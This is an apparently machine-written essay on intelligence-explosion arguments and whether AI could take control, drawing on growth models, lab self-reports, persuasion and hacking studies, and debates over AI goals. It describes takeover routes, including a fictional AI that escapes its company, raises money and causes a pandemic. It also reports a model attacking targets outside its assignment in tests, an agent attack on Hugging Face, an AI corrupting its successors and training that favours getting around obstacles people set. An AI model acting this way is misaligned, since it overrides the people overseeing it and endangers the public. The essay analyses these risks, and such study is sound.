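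Physical limits also eventually stop growth. Chips with more transistors packed into them are harder to cool, new semiconductor plants cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across. Thorstad concludes that any route to better AI will run into such limits. But a limit matters to the argument only if it stops growth before AI far surpasses human intelligence. Yudkowsky compares the reassurance that growth must stop somewhere to saying that a supernova is not infinitely hot.

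Thorstad's last reason is that huge increases in computing power have produced only modest gains in performance. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reserves, exponential increases in computing power led to roughly linear improvement. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but he doubts that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

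Whether progress looks linear, however, depends on the scale, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out using the same chess example. Elo ratings, the usual measure of a player's strength, are logarithmic, and every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. A steady rise in a program's rating is therefore an exponential rise in its odds of beating a given opponent. Chollet's claim that science advances linearly has the same weakness, since there is no agreed unit of scientific progress. Thorstad's challenge still partly stands, because he asked defenders to say which scale matters and why scoring higher on it should make a system better at designing AI.

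Thorstad finds that the best-known defences don't meet this challenge. Chalmers argued that increases in intelligence lead to at least proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that a fairly small difference in ability between Turing and an average person led to a very large difference in results, since Turing designed the computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, and that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing machines. Bostrom based his faster model on ability doubling every 18 months with roughly constant research effort, but the effort behind Moore's law rose greatly. Both criticisms are sound, and they leave the case for an explosion unproven.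 Thorstad's own evidence makes an explosion doubtful but doesn't show that r must be below 1.

### Why the length of each cycle matters

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but companies improve AI in steps. They must design, train and test a model before it can help build the next one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and argues that it largely determines whether growth can run away.

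In the table above, A becomes infinite at time 2 when r is 1.5. If the system can use its new abilities only at the end of each half unit of time, A instead goes from 1 to 1.5, then to about 2.4, 4.3 and 8.8. It is still finite at time 2 because the system has completed only four cycles, each of which added a finite amount. As long as cycles cannot become shorter than some minimum length, A stays finite at any given time, however large the finite gain from each cycle. Growth can still be faster than exponential.

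The result is very different if the cycles keep getting shorter. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example of what Chalmers calls a speed explosion. In his example, every doubling of chip speed also doubles the speed of the AIs doing the research, which halves the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. With cycles that shorten like this, adding the same small amount of ability each time would be enough to reach infinity.

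Real improvement cycles probably cannot keep getting shorter until they take almost no time. The paper notes that replacing today's chip-making technology could take decades and improving a model's main training run takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around a model within seconds, but that alone is unlikely to keep improving the AI for long. The paper therefore considers a gradual transition plausible. Progress at the pace of human research would give way to a period of rising growth rates, then to steady growth at a much faster machine pace, and finally to a plateau. The analysis is theoretical, so it cannot establish how fast the machine pace would be or when the plateau would come.

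The paper also shows that an explosion would be hard to recognize early. If some measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would be faster than exponential, but it would not necessarily be heading for infinity. That would depend on growth at much higher levels of ability, which nobody could have measured yet. The paper suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, which would at least track the quantity on which the result depends.

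### An explosion made of many minds

Chollet's idea that human intelligence belongs to civilization has also led researchers to expect a different kind of intelligence explosion. In March 2026, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas argued in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that the usual picture of one giant mind improving itself is "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption". All three belong to Google's Paradigms of Intelligence research team.

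They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds rather than from better individual brains. Primates became more intelligent as their social groups grew, language let each generation build on the last, and writing and bureaucracy helped people coordinate over longer periods. They say a Sumerian grain-accounting system was more intelligent than the scribe who kept the accounts, in the sense that the scribe did not understand what the system did for the whole economy.

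AI would continue the series, since language models learn from the accumulated record of people communicating. Evans and colleagues expect billions of people to work with even more AI agents in changing combinations. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, divide the work among the copies and combine the results. The researchers compare the growth of this kind of intelligence to that of a city.

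Companies now correct a model's behaviour largely through human feedback. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that it can work for billions of agents. They want safety research to turn towards institutions with defined roles, like those of a court, in which AI systems and people check one another. For example, a labour ministry's AI might examine a company's hiring software for discrimination.

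This usefully corrects the picture of a lone machine, but as a forecast it depends on an analogy with a few very different events, some of which took many thousands of years. It doesn't give a growth rate, so it is compatible with a high or a low r. The Forethought model of research labour also involves many machines, because it describes growth in the number of AI researchers.

An intelligence explosion among many AI agents could still end in a takeover. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A population of agents might also be less diverse than a city, because many of them could be copies of the same model with the same faults. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also raises the possibility that one AI system with harmful goals could deliberately corrupt all its successors. Having AI systems check each other would help only if the checkers did not share the faults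 they were looking for.

### The evidence for "societies of thought"

Evans and colleagues support their view with *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), a study by an overlapping team. The team gave 8,262 problems to two models trained to write out their reasoning before they answer, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four models without this training. They then used another AI model to check the reasoning for signs of conversation, such as asking and answering questions, changing perspective, disagreeing and reconciling different views.

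The reasoning models showed more of this behaviour, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for how much text each model wrote. DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart to ask and answer its own questions, and about 21 points more likely to change perspective. The AI judge agreed reasonably well with a human rater. It could also tell human speakers apart in debate transcripts with the names removed, although its accuracy fell from 82% with two speakers to 69% with four.

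To find out whether this behaviour improves reasoning, the researchers altered a smaller model's internal activity while it played Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for instance, a player can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The researchers found a pattern in the model's activity that usually accompanies expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". Strengthening this pattern raised the model's accuracy over 1,024 puzzles from 27.1% to 54.8%, and weakening it reduced accuracy to 23.8%.

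That is strong evidence that the pattern matters in this game, but weaker evidence that conversation matters. Strengthening a randomly chosen conversational pattern improved accuracy by only about 4 percentage points more than strengthening a non-conversational one. The successful pattern also made the model check its results and go back over its steps more often. "Oh!" may help because it interrupts mistaken reasoning, as it can for someone working alone.

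In a third experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a small model on Countdown and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format. Over 250 rounds of training, its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and it began to question and contradict itself more often without being rewarded for it. Models that had first studied examples of dialogue learned faster than models that had studied correct solutions in a single voice, scoring 38% compared with 28% after 40 rounds. In a different model, the scores were 40% and 18% after 150 rounds. But the first model eventually caught up without any examples of dialogue, so the examples sped up learning but weren't necessary.

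The researchers acknowledge that these training experiments used small models and simple tasks, and they decline to say whether a model simulates a group or a single mind that imagines one. Evans and colleagues go beyond this evidence when they write that the conversational structure "causally accounts" for reasoning models' advantage on hard problems, since the direct intervention was on one small model playing an arithmetic game. The study may even count against their wider forecast, because if one model can produce a useful debate by itself, it can gain some of the benefits of a group without needing one.

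### How much AI has sped up AI research

By late 2026, companies could compare these theories with their own records, though much of the evidence is self-reported. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and the company used its own models to make the ratings.

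These figures show a rapid change in who does the work, but they don't measure how fast AI improves. Anthropic also reported in September that it had found no sustained twofold speed-up. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks helps explain how both findings can be true. If 26% of a project took no time and the rest took as long as before, the project would finish only about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because people have to check what it does.

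OpenAI's figures, also self-reported, suggest a similar stage. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took the agents four to eight hours. A growth equation in which AI alone drives improvement therefore does not yet describe this work.

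Outside researchers have found a similar gap between doing the engineering and producing good research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 on two research questions from unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, and newer models have come out since.

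In software development, a large increase in coding can lead to a much smaller increase in finished products. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Chollet's account would predict this, since testing, decisions and customers' attention remain as limits when coding gets faster. AI research may have different limits, especially computing power for experiments.

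The best independent check on the overall pace is Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch found that the best score rose roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. A later estimate, with data up to 1 September 2026, was 14 points a year since September 2024. AI progress thus sped up in 2024 and has been fairly steady since, even as AI took over more of the work. However, the share of research that Claude leads rose only during 2026, and models that benefit from it may not be out yet. A straight line on the index also doesn't prove that r is 1 or less, because the units of any such index are partly a matter of choice.

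### Takeover without an explosion

Even without an explosion, AI progress could become dangerously fast. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of AI that makes research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve of progress. Society would then face ten years of progress every year. Each new model could be a much larger advance on the last, leaving less chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems. Thorstad's arguments against a thousandfold increase do little to rule out a tenfold one.

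Thorstad accepts that some arguments for catastrophic risk, such as the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's, do not depend on an intelligence explosion, but he thinks they face difficulties that Bostrom's avoids. If AI improves more slowly, competing projects have time to catch up and people have time to respond, so a single system is less likely to gain control of everything. Less powerful systems would also have to take over by more ordinary means, such as hacking and money, and he says nobody has shown in enough detail how these would lead to lasting control. His point about time holds if people use it to respond, but competing companies might instead use it for the gradual handover of control that Altman rejected.

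His remaining objection is that a more distant threat gives people less reason to act now, since safety methods for today's AI might not suit later systems and future generations may be better able to handle the problem. But slower growth does not necessarily mean the danger is distant. Its timing also depends on how far today's systems are from being able to take control, which the growth equation does not include.

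## Does greater intelligence give the power to take control?

People who think AI could take control often start by comparing humans with other animals. Gorillas are stronger than humans, but their survival now depends on human decisions, and the usual explanation is that humans are more intelligent. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used this comparison to suggest that humanity's fate would depend on a machine more intelligent than people.

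The comparison between humans and gorillas assumes that intelligence gave humans their power and would do the same for a machine. The second assumption could fail even if the first is right, because a machine would run on power stations that people built and could switch off, whereas humans never depended on gorillas in this way.

A reader of the magazine The Argument objected that defenders of the claim that intelligence brings control choose convenient animals. Yudkowsky likes to mention horses, whose numbers people largely control. But people are nowhere near eradicating the mosquito that spreads malaria, though they would be much better off without it. Rats, pigeons and poison ivy also thrive despite human hostility. This is a good objection to the idea that a superior intelligence would always get what it wants. It is less reassuring about takeover, because a species can survive without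 being in charge, and because mosquitoes survive by being tiny, numerous and quick to breed, while humans are more like gorillas in all three respects.

### Large brains or shared culture?

A person alone in a forest, without tools or education, would not dominate anything. Many anthropologists therefore attribute human power to cumulative culture, in which each generation keeps what earlier ones learned and adds to it. Chollet's claim that most human intelligence lies in civilization is a version of this idea.

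In a well-known test published in *Science* in 2007, the psychologist Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tasks to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tasks were physical, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, comparing quantities and choosing a tool. Others were social, such as copying a solution, following someone's gaze and working out what a person was trying to do. On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both scored about 68%, and the orangutans about 63%. On the social tasks, the children scored about 74% and the apes only 33% to 36%.

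If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have scored highest on both kinds of task. According to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the results did not support that explanation. They proposed instead that humans have a special talent for learning from each other.

But the comparison has weaknesses. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children had most of their mental development ahead of them. Human adults would do far better than chimpanzees on physical problems, and the experiment cannot show how much of that improvement comes from brain growth and how much from teaching. The experimenters were also human, which may have helped the children on the social tasks. And in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer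 (2012) gave the tasks to 18 macaques and baboons, which did about as well as the apes. Either monkeys are cleverer than most researchers had assumed, or the tasks are too coarse to detect some real differences between species.

Culture also depends on brains. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* notes that brain size in the human lineage roughly tripled over the last few million years, despite serious drawbacks such as more difficult births. The paper compares two explanations. One is that people needed bigger brains to outwit rivals who were also getting cleverer. The other is that bigger brains let people learn more from others, and the growing stock of knowledge then made bigger brains more useful. In both, intelligence and social life reinforce each other. A chimpanzee raised in a human home grows up around the same culture as a human child but doesn't learn to write. So intelligence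 was necessary for human dominance, but not enough.

The cultural explanation is less reassuring about AI than it may seem, because language models learn from the written record of human culture. A contributor to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Tool use and intelligence* thought an AI's chances of dominance would depend on how much of humanity's stock of tools and knowledge it could use. It could easily use anything on Wikipedia, but not skills that nobody has written down or tools that require a body. The contributor still gave "a decent probability" to dominance by an AI more intelligent than people, because it might force people to do what it couldn't do itself.

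### Narayanan and Kapoor on power

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that the debate should focus on power instead of intelligence. They defined power as "the ability to modify one's environment" and attributed its growth in humans to better technology, not better brains.

The Spanish conquest of Mexico supports the distinction between intelligence and power. The Spaniards were no more intelligent than the Aztecs. They won with steel, horses, a smallpox epidemic, and many thousands of local allies who had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. The conquest is also a warning, because the Spaniards began with only a few hundred soldiers and did not have to bring an army large enough to hold the country.

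In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who are using it, because every improvement in AI makes its users more capable too.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply from 2026, objects that this is true only by definition, because it credits people with whatever the AI does. Its example is chess. After losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov promoted "centaur" teams of a person and a computer, and in 2017 he still argued that they could beat the strongest program playing alone. The reply estimates that the human had stopped contributing anything by about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a person in such a team can now do little better than follow the computer's advice. They attribute this to the computer's speed, and think that few other tasks are like chess.

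People can use an AI's abilities only while it works for them. If it tried to take control, they would have to rely on other AI systems that still obeyed them, and those might be weaker or have the same faults.

Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, so it cannot overcome them by improving its own design. For example, a brilliant program still can't spend money from an account it has no access to, though this limit holds only as long as the program can't gain access. They also wrote that risks arise when people deploy AI, rather than when they develop it, which gives society many chances to intervene. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence against this claim about deployment, since it began during a test.

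### Thinking and experiments

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made a different objection in his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on his website, The Technium. He used the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress. He argued that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading every published paper and thinking hard. Researchers have to run experiments on living cells, which take days, months or years because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still need a particle collider.

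Kelly expected the objection that a computer could simulate the experiments. He answered that a simulation runs faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out, and scientists have to check against the real thing whether the omission matters. He thought a simulation of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body. But he accepted that AI would greatly speed up science.

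Yudkowsky has made a much stronger claim about what pure thought can achieve. In a 2008 passage that a reader quoted at Understanding AI, a newsletter, he wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though it might not be its leading hypothesis. With that qualification, he concedes much of Kelly's point. For a falling apple, Newton's and Einstein's theories differ by something like one part in a billion, far less than a webcam can record, so the machine would need better instruments to find out that general relativity was right.

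AlphaFold illustrates both sides of the argument. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says that the accuracy of protein structure prediction had been stuck at about 40% before AlphaFold raised it to about 90%, so the existing data contained much more information than people had managed to extract. But AlphaFold was trained on protein structures that laboratories had spent decades working out.

Better thinking can also reduce the number of experiments. A project that needs twelve month-long experiments in sequence will take at least a year, however fast the researchers think. But a cleverer researcher might choose experiments so well that three were enough, and could run unrelated ones at the same time in different laboratories. Kelly's objection is therefore strong against stories in which a machine invents an unstoppable weapon overnight, but it doesn't rule out a machine that works quickly over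 several years. The objection also applies only to plans that need new science, and a machine might not need any to steal money, break into computers or persuade people.

### How a takeover could succeed

Yudkowsky and Soares make the strongest case that a machine could win. In *Isn't there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that no human ability is permanently beyond machines, because brains are made of parts that people can study. They also call the question "not especially relevant", because an AI does not have to win in a human way.

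In the book's story, an imaginary AI called Sable gets copies of itself out of its company's control, obtains money online, and uses people, most of whom don't know who they are working for. It needs human workers at first, so it doesn't try to kill everyone at once. It causes a pandemic that leaves the survivors dependent on AI for medicine and labour, and they build the computers and robots that eventually make them unnecessary. Yudkowsky and Soares don't predict these particular events. They argue that humans can be sure of losing to such an AI without knowing how, just as a chess player can be sure of losing to the best program without foreseeing its moves.

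Their case, and others like it, depends on four advantages.

The most obvious advantage is speed. A system that thought 10,000 times as fast as a person could do about 27 years of thinking in a day. It would still have to wait for the world to respond, as Kelly says, but it could prepare for every likely response while it waited.

Machines can also copy themselves. Raising and training an engineer takes about two decades, while a company can start another copy of a model as soon as it has a free computer. The copies can share what they learn and work without sleep. But they need hardware, and large data centres are visible and use a lot of electricity.

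An AI could use money and networks to make up for its lack of a body, since someone who accepts paid work by email may never meet the employer. One objection, which Chollet also raised, is that the most intelligent people are not the most powerful. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that powerful people hire physicists, and that an AI could hire both people and other AIs.

Finally, people may hand over control themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to make an AI prove itself on less important tasks before trusting it with important ones, and think that poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be worth using. The reply says that the American armed forces already use AI widely, that the Pentagon asked for unrestricted access to Anthropic's best model for "all lawful purposes", and that competing developers have a reason to tolerate errors. These examples show that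 powerful institutions want to use AI for serious work quickly, but not that anyone has given up the ability to take back control.

The comparison with chess leaves out the starting position. Chess players begin with equal pieces, so the better player wins, but a good human player would beat a program that had to start without most of its pieces. In a contest with AI, people would start with control of the armies, the factories and the power switches, and nobody knows how much extra intelligence an AI would need to overcome that advantage. Handing over control matters so much because it reduces people's advantage before any contest begins.

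### The ceiling on forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor think that in many tasks even perfect performance would be only slightly better than a skilled human's. *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan based on their essay, describes three types of limits on human ability. In chess, people cannot calculate enough; in medical research, they lack knowledge; and in writing, the limits are intrinsic to the task. More computing power removes only the limit on calculation, and Narayanan concludes that most tasks are not like chess.

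The original essay uses the term "irreducible error" for mistakes that nobody can avoid because the outcome is partly random. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a certain kind of event happens 30% of the time and no available information shows when.

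| Forecast each time | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.21 |
| 40% | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.25 |

If the available information supports a 30% chance of an event, a forecaster who says 30% has an expected Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. A superintelligence with the same information could not improve on that. A forecaster who says 40% has an expected score of 0.22, which is very close to the limit.

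On this basis, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams and had simple software. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied that humans evolved on the African savanna, where nothing selected for the best possible forecasting accuracy, so it would be a strange coincidence if they had reached it. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in AI as Normal Technology that they meant human forecasters with polls, statistics and training, who will have AI as well, rather than human biology. They also accepted that better data lowers the irreducible error, which makes the prediction harder to test. If an AI did much better than people by finding useful information they had missed, one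 could say either that the limit on accuracy had risen or that people had never been near it.

The forecasting prediction has held so far, though perhaps not for much longer. *AI is Not Normal Technology* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting competitions for people and AI models, found that language models had overtaken the median member of the public. They were still about 20% behind superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, but the institute's latest projection was that they would catch up by mid-2027. The paper goes too far in saying that events are already falsifying the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor said only that AI would not do meaningfully better, so the models would have to overtake superforecasters, not just match them, to put the prediction to the test. The projection also assumes that progress will continue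 in a straight line, but if there is a ceiling just above the superforecasters' level, progress should slow as the models approach it.

If events can't be forecast very well, that would limit a machine's long-range plans as much as a government's. But someone who can change events has less need to predict them. A burglar who cuts the phone line, for example, doesn't have to predict whether the owner will call the police.

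### AI against expert persuaders

The evidence on persuasion is better, because researchers have compared AI directly with experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged typed messages with a human or an AI that argued for the position, usually for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

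The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey participants to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four of the debaters had been world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers later invited them back for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

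| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI was more persuasive than every group of humans, and no individual human had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. Among people who had opposed the position they discussed, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group.

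The AI's lead over the coached debaters came mostly from writing more. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took around 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead disappeared, and the factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, whether or not the claims were true, and people were poor at noticing false ones.

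This complicates the argument of Narayanan and Kapoor, who treated chess as a special case because speed matters so much in it. Persuasion in typed conversation also depended on speed. The AI could succeed by producing more arguments in the time available, even if it didn't understand people better than a champion debater.

Even so, the study did not test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about getting people to act against their own interests. People give nothing up when they change a stated opinion on a survey. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and AI raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus, compared with 6.6% for professional fundraisers. The money was real, but the amount was tiny and many people like giving to charity. Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticized an earlier test with a £20 bonus for that reason. *AI is Not Normal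 Technology* points to suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. These cases are serious evidence that chatbots can be dangerous to vulnerable people, but they provide no comparison between AI and trained human manipulators.

The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on people's opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, the human effect had almost vanished, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. The participants were also volunteers paid to talk to a stranger, and people who do not want to listen are much harder to reach. A single conversation is therefore unlikely to win someone's lasting loyalty. An AI that talks to the same person every day might do better, but the study did not test that.

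### Breaking into computers

AI has improved quickly at computer security, which is more relevant to the Hugging Face attack than persuasion is. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that recent progress on its security tasks was faster than the earlier trend.

In September, the institute described simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra, run before its release with OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse turned off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, without being asked to. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%. The tests show that a model can complete a complicated attack without a person guiding it. They do not measure how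 often this would happen in ordinary use, because the attacks were simulated and the public version has the filters.

Defenders can use the same abilities to find and repair weaknesses first, and Narayanan and Kapoor would expect people to benefit this way. This helps most when organizations install the repairs quickly, and less with old equipment that is hard to update, including some that runs factories and power networks.

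### Who keeps the power stations running?

An AI system could be better than people at persuasion or hacking and still be unable to govern a territory. A system that broke into an electricity company might cause a blackout, but that would also cut power to the computers it ran on. To keep control, it would need a steady supply of electricity, cooling, replacement chips and repairs, and it would have to protect them from people who wanted to stop it.

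There is almost no direct evidence that AI could do this. The tests described above measure whether a system can change someone's mind or get into a computer, and they usually last minutes, hours or days. None measures whether a system can keep its gains for years. Robots still fail at many household tasks, which suggests that machines cannot yet do the physical work. A reader at Understanding AI quoted the claim that few if any robots are agile enough to repair overhead power lines or underground cables.

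For now, an AI in control would need people to work for it. Readers of the newsletter disagreed about how hard it would be to recruit them. One pointed out that false beliefs regularly move people to act, as in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, so the need for human workers can't be relied on to prevent a takeover. Another replied that sincere believers drive such movements and that much of their appeal is social, and doubted that software could start one from nothing.

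An AI may not need to persuade people, however. Power station workers come to work for their wages, whether or not they believe in the company's owners. Empires have often ruled in a similar way. In about 1900, roughly a thousand senior officials, nearly all of them British, administered some 300 million people in India, relying on Indian clerks, police and soldiers. But rulers who depend on their subjects' work are vulnerable if enough subjects refuse to do it. A strike could defeat an AI in the same position, provided that people realized what was happening and could agree to act together. An AI that controlled their communications could make that difficult.

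Robots could gradually remove this protection without any AI planning it. Each company that automates a warehouse or a power plant to save money reduces the number of people whose cooperation an AI would need to take control. One way to measure the danger would be to find out how long a data centre and its electricity supply could run without workers. With today's robots, they would run only until the first serious fault that had to be repaired by hand.

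## Would a machine without a living body want control?

A machine that could keep its own power stations running would still need a reason to take control of them. Some critics of the singularity story doubt it would ever have one. They say people see ambition in animals and in each other, and wrongly assume that anything intelligent must share it.

### Ambition as a product of evolution

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019) that intelligence doesn't bring a drive to dominate. They think films like *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*, in which computers attack people to save themselves, confuse the two. They compare intelligence to horns or sharp claws, which help an animal get what it wants but don't determine what it wants. Animals' wants came from natural selection, which favoured those that tried to survive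 and breed. AI systems never went through that process, so they had no need to develop a survival instinct.

Zador and LeCun draw their evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Zador and LeCun conclude that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker had made a similar point in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), a short essay for the website Edge. He accused people who predict an AI takeover of projecting the psychology of an alpha male onto intelligence itself, and found it telling that many of them never imagine AI developing along female lines.

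These examples show that intelligence does not always come with a desire for power. But people also take control of things for other reasons. A government may seize a valley to build a reservoir without wanting to dominate the farmers who live there.

The most detailed version of the argument comes from Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. Like Jaeger, he starts from autopoiesis.

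1. A living thing must keep producing itself or die, so some conditions are good for it and others are bad.
2. Evolution gave animals internal signals that stand in for natural selection. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it.
3. Animals compete for scarce resources, so evolution also favoured selfishness and, in social species, a drive for high rank.
4. A language model does not maintain itself. Its goals come from its users, and developers select it for being useful to them.
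5. So it has no motive of its own to survive, compete or dominate.

Heylighen says that if the electricity failed, a model would stop and data centre staff would have to restore the power. He thinks selection for usefulness tends to make AI submissive, to the point of flattering people whose own beliefs endanger them.

The weak point is the fourth step. Developers also train AI agents to complete long tasks, and they reinforce whatever behaviour leads to success. Heylighen himself describes this training as a faster version of evolution's trial and error. If getting around obstacles leads to success, the training will favour it, even when people put the obstacles there on purpose. He also accepts that a helpful AI might act unethically for its user, for example by looking for incriminating information about the user's boss to save the user's job. He expects safety training to prevent this,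 but the example shows that a machine could do harm without any selfish motive.

### Could a brilliant machine have a foolish goal?

Zador and LeCun say that intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it. That is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom also agrees that a machine need not have human drives. This reassures Zador and LeCun, but Bostrom worries that the machine may also lack human restraints. In a passage quoted in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, he wrote that members of an intelligent social species might care about loyalty, fairness and reputation, while an artificial mind might care about none of them.

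Other critics reject the orthogonality thesis itself. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) objects to two well-known thought experiments. In Bostrom's, a superintelligent machine uses up the earth's resources to make paperclips. In one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a machine assigned to restore carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level decides to reduce the human population to zero. Mitchell thinks both assume that a machine could be superintelligent without basic common sense. In people, she argues, intelligence forms one system with emotions, desires, a sense of self and an everyday understanding of the world, and it is not clear that anyone could separate them. On this view, the idea of a brilliant machine with an idiotic goal makes no sense.

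Neurology offers some support for her view of people. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio described a patient, Elliot, who lost much of his capacity for emotion after a brain tumour and surgery to remove it. He still did well on intelligence tests but could not make sensible decisions about his work or money. Emotions evidently help people decide what matters. However, this is evidence about human brains, and a machine might do the same job with a different mechanism.

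Mitchell's argument is strongest against the idea that a machine would misunderstand its instructions. A system clever enough to reorganize the world's industry would surely know that nobody wanted to die to protect the climate. But it could understand what people wanted without caring enough to act on it, just as a swindler can understand exactly what a victim wants.

Heylighen gives a more technical reason why intelligence and values might be inseparable. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which makes 30^60, or roughly 4 × 10^88, possible games. That is more than the number of particles in the universe, so no computer could examine them all. An intelligent system therefore has to ignore nearly all its options, and Heylighen says it uses values to choose which ones to consider. He argues that language models learn human values along with human knowledge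 because their training texts contain both. He says there is zero probability that a model asked to design an efficient paperclip factory would suggest human bodies as raw material.

Chess and Go programs are counterexamples to the general claim. AlphaGo Zero could not examine every possible game, but it learned which moves were worth considering by playing against itself, with winning as its only goal. An intelligent system needs some sense of what is relevant, but that sense can serve a single goal and include no human ethics. Heylighen could answer that the real world is much less orderly than Go. A language model could still learn from human texts what is relevant, and later training could change what it aims for. Those texts include crime novels, war histories and court records, so a model learns from them how people do terrible things as well as why they shouldn't.

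### From fetching coffee to resisting shutdown

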